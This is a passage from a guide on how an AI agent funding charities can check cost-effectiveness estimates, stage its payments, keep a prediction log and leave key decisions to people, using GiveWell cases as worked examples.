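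A survey would be worth at most $2,000 to a donor with $10,000, which is too little to justify commissioning one. An agent that acts for small donors can still run the cheap checks and prefer evaluators that pay for the expensive ones.

### Before paying

For each figure, the agent should first record the source, date and unit, who measured the important inputs, and which adjustments the estimate already includes. For vitamin A, these would include the discount on the trial results and GiveWell's cut of about 15% for overlap with programmes that give children an antibiotic. The agent should then discount only what the record shows nobody has discounted yet.

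Next, the agent should find out which inputs could change its choice. Suppose a vaccination programme has an estimate of 24x and the runner-up has 16x. The vaccination programme loses its lead if its true value is a third below its estimate.

| Input | Estimate | Value at which the two programmes tie |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per child | $20 | $30 |
| Risk of death without vaccination | 6% | 4% |
| Children who would get vaccinated anyway | 70% | 80% |

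The last input deserves the most attention, because a shift of only ten percentage points would change the decision, and GiveWell's figure for New Incentives shifted by nine when GiveWell rechecked it. Errors that can't change the decision can wait. When an outside reviewer listed suspected errors in GiveWell's 2022 models, GiveWell replied that each one either wasn't an error or wouldn't have changed its grants. An agent that funds only the top-ranked programme has to check smaller errors too, because they can change which programme ranks first.

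Some of the best checks need only public data and a little arithmetic. GiveWell noticed that its assumptions for some Nigerian states implied that malaria was behind nearly all deaths, directly or indirectly, so it reduced an adjustment to lower that share. GiveWell's June 2026 webinar described another case, in which modelled figures showed a heavy burden of vaccine-preventable disease in a place where good recent evidence showed that most children were vaccinated. GiveWell concluded that the modelled figures were probably too high and didn't fund the programme.

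An agent that funds several programmes in one place should also check whether they prevent the same deaths. In Burkina Faso, children eligible for the malaria vaccine account for about 60% of malaria deaths. GiveWell expected the vaccine to reach 60% of these children and cut their mortality by 40%. The vaccine would therefore prevent about 14% of malaria deaths (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4) before any nets were distributed. Adding separate estimates for vaccines and nets would count those deaths twice, even if each estimate were correct on its own. GiveWell adjusts for overlaps of more than 10%.

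### Paying in stages

Often the programme doesn't exist yet, so nobody can survey its users before paying. In that case, the agent can pay for a small part of the programme and look at the results before paying for the rest.

In the example of A and B, with equal chances and a survey that costs $900,000, the agent can do the survey first if A is already running somewhere similar. It can then give away the remaining $9.1 million at an average of 20x, which comes to 18.2x over the whole $10 million. If A is new, the agent can give it $2 million, survey the people it reaches, and then send the other $7.1 million to whichever programme is better. The first $2 million earns 16x on average and the rest earns 20x, for 17.4x overall, which is worse than checking first but better than the 16x from paying everything at once.

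Some programmes are hard to fund in small instalments. A charity can't hire staff for two months and then wait for an agent's decision, and it may lose a bulk discount on supplies. It usually makes more sense to stage payments by district or by year. Before it starts, the charity should know what result it needs to get the next payment, who will measure it, and how much notice it will get if the money stops. Helen Keller Intl's early exit from two Nigerian states shows why notice matters.

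The condition shouldn't depend on a number the charity reports about itself. If the next $7.1 million depends on the charity's own count of users, the charity has a strong reason to count generously.

Grant conditions can also cover what other funders do. After the United States cut its foreign aid in 2025, GiveWell made some grants that required recipients to return unused money if American funding resumed before the campaigns began. With such a condition, the funder's estimate depends less on guessing whether a government would have paid anyway, because the funder gets some of the money back if that happens.

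### Monitoring that the charity doesn't run

The dispensers case shows why surveys should be independent, but hiring outsiders doesn't guarantee good data. GiveWell's researchers followed surveyors in Uganda and Nigeria and found them working long days under time pressure, conditions in which they were more likely to skip hard-to-reach households. The programme may miss those households too, so the survey can overstate how many people it serves. GiveWell's guidelines now include tracking surveyors by GPS and going back to check that a random sample of the households really took part.

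It also helps to measure things that don't depend on anyone's memory. A course of seasonal malaria medicine takes three days. A health worker oversees the first dose, and parents give the other two at home. GiveWell lowers its estimate by 6% for missed doses, based largely on the charity's monitoring. It is now paying for dried-blood tests in Burkina Faso to see whether children get the later doses. The AI critics had recommended such tests in 2025, though GiveWell already knew about the problem.

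National surveys are free for an agent to use and come from people with no stake in the charity. GiveWell compared one in Nigeria with New Incentives' own surveys and found that the national survey generally showed smaller changes in vaccination than the charity's data did. GiveWell didn't change its decisions, because the national samples were small and the charity works in only parts of each state, but it looked more closely at the states where the two sources differed most.

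An agent should be suspicious of a monitoring report that lists no problems. Elie Hassenfeld, who runs GiveWell, said that when a charity reports no problems at all, the report can't be quite right. When GiveWell sent interviewers to ask about net campaigns in the Democratic Republic of Congo, they heard about fraud, distributors who favoured people they knew, and people using nets to build log rafts. GiveWell found this consistent with its existing assumptions. It used AI to help process the interviews, which it says it couldn't have done before.

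### The prediction log

Before each payment, the agent should write down what it expects, how sure it is, and who will decide whether it was right. For a grant to A, the log might begin like this:

| Prediction | Forecast | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| An outside survey confirms the charity's count of users | 50% | The survey firm |
| Cost per user stays within 20% of the budget | 80% | Audited accounts |
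| Another funder pays for B within a year if the agent doesn't | 30% | Published grant lists |

Each prediction in the agent's log should be one that someone will be able to check. The log should cover the inputs that matter most, unlike GiveWell's forecasts about New Incentives, which left out enrollment. It should also include programmes the agent turned down, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit old entries.

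After some grants finish, the agent can use the log to correct its own error spread, with the same calculation as for GiveWell's lookbacks. If the log ratios average well below zero, the agent's estimates are too optimistic, and it should lower them all.

Suppose the agent has assumed an error spread of 0.6 on the log scale but finds a spread of 0.9 in ten finished grants. If its prior has a median of 8x and a spread of 0.5, the discount formula now keeps 24% of the log distance between the prior median and an estimate, down from 41%. The agent therefore discounts an estimate of 24x to 10.4x instead of 12.5x, and may now prefer a lower estimate with better evidence.

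With only ten results, an observed spread of 0.9 is compatible with a true spread of about 0.6 to 1.6 if errors follow a bell curve on the log scale, so the agent might reasonably move only part of the way toward 0.9 until it has more results. Errors that the first and later estimates share also won't show up in the log. It would help to keep a separate spread for results that outsiders measured and use it for new charities that nobody independent has visited.

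### What a person should decide

Value judgements, such as how much a child's life counts for relative to income, belong to the donor.

A person should also make the decision if the agent proposes something hard to undo, such as ending support for a programme that families rely on, or if a payment is above a set limit. The same applies if the top estimate is far higher than all the others, or if the choice changes when someone rewords the question or slightly adjusts the prior. The owner should write these rules in advance and have ordinary software apply them. The rules are safer than having the agent ask for help whenever it reports low confidence, because Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's results on confidence scores suggest that it would often ask at the wrong times.

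Decisions near a funding bar should also go to a person. The estimate can't settle them, but information from outside the model might, and some of it isn't in any published report an agent could read. GiveWell once asked someone who knew the area whether a charity was well placed to advise a particular government, and was told that other groups might be better suited. On another occasion, a conversation with a funder at a conference led GiveWell to drop a grant of roughly $10 million that it might otherwise have made.

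Whoever reviews an allocation has limited time, and an agent can produce a persuasive explanation for almost any choice. The reviewer should skip the explanation at first and ask for the following:

- The original page for each figure that affects the choice, so that the reviewer can open a few and see whether the numbers match.
- Every estimate that the agent compared, including the ones it discarded.
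- The prior, with proof that the agent wrote it down before it saw the estimates.
- The input that would most easily reverse the decision, how far it would have to move, and who measured it.
- Confirmation from the charity or an evaluator that the funding gap is still open.
- The results of repeated runs with the charities in a different order.
- The prediction log for earlier grants, including the failures.

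If the reviewer has time to check only one input, it should probably be the one whose error would most easily reverse the decision. When that input comes only from the charity being funded, the reviewer should hold back most of the payment until someone else has measured it.
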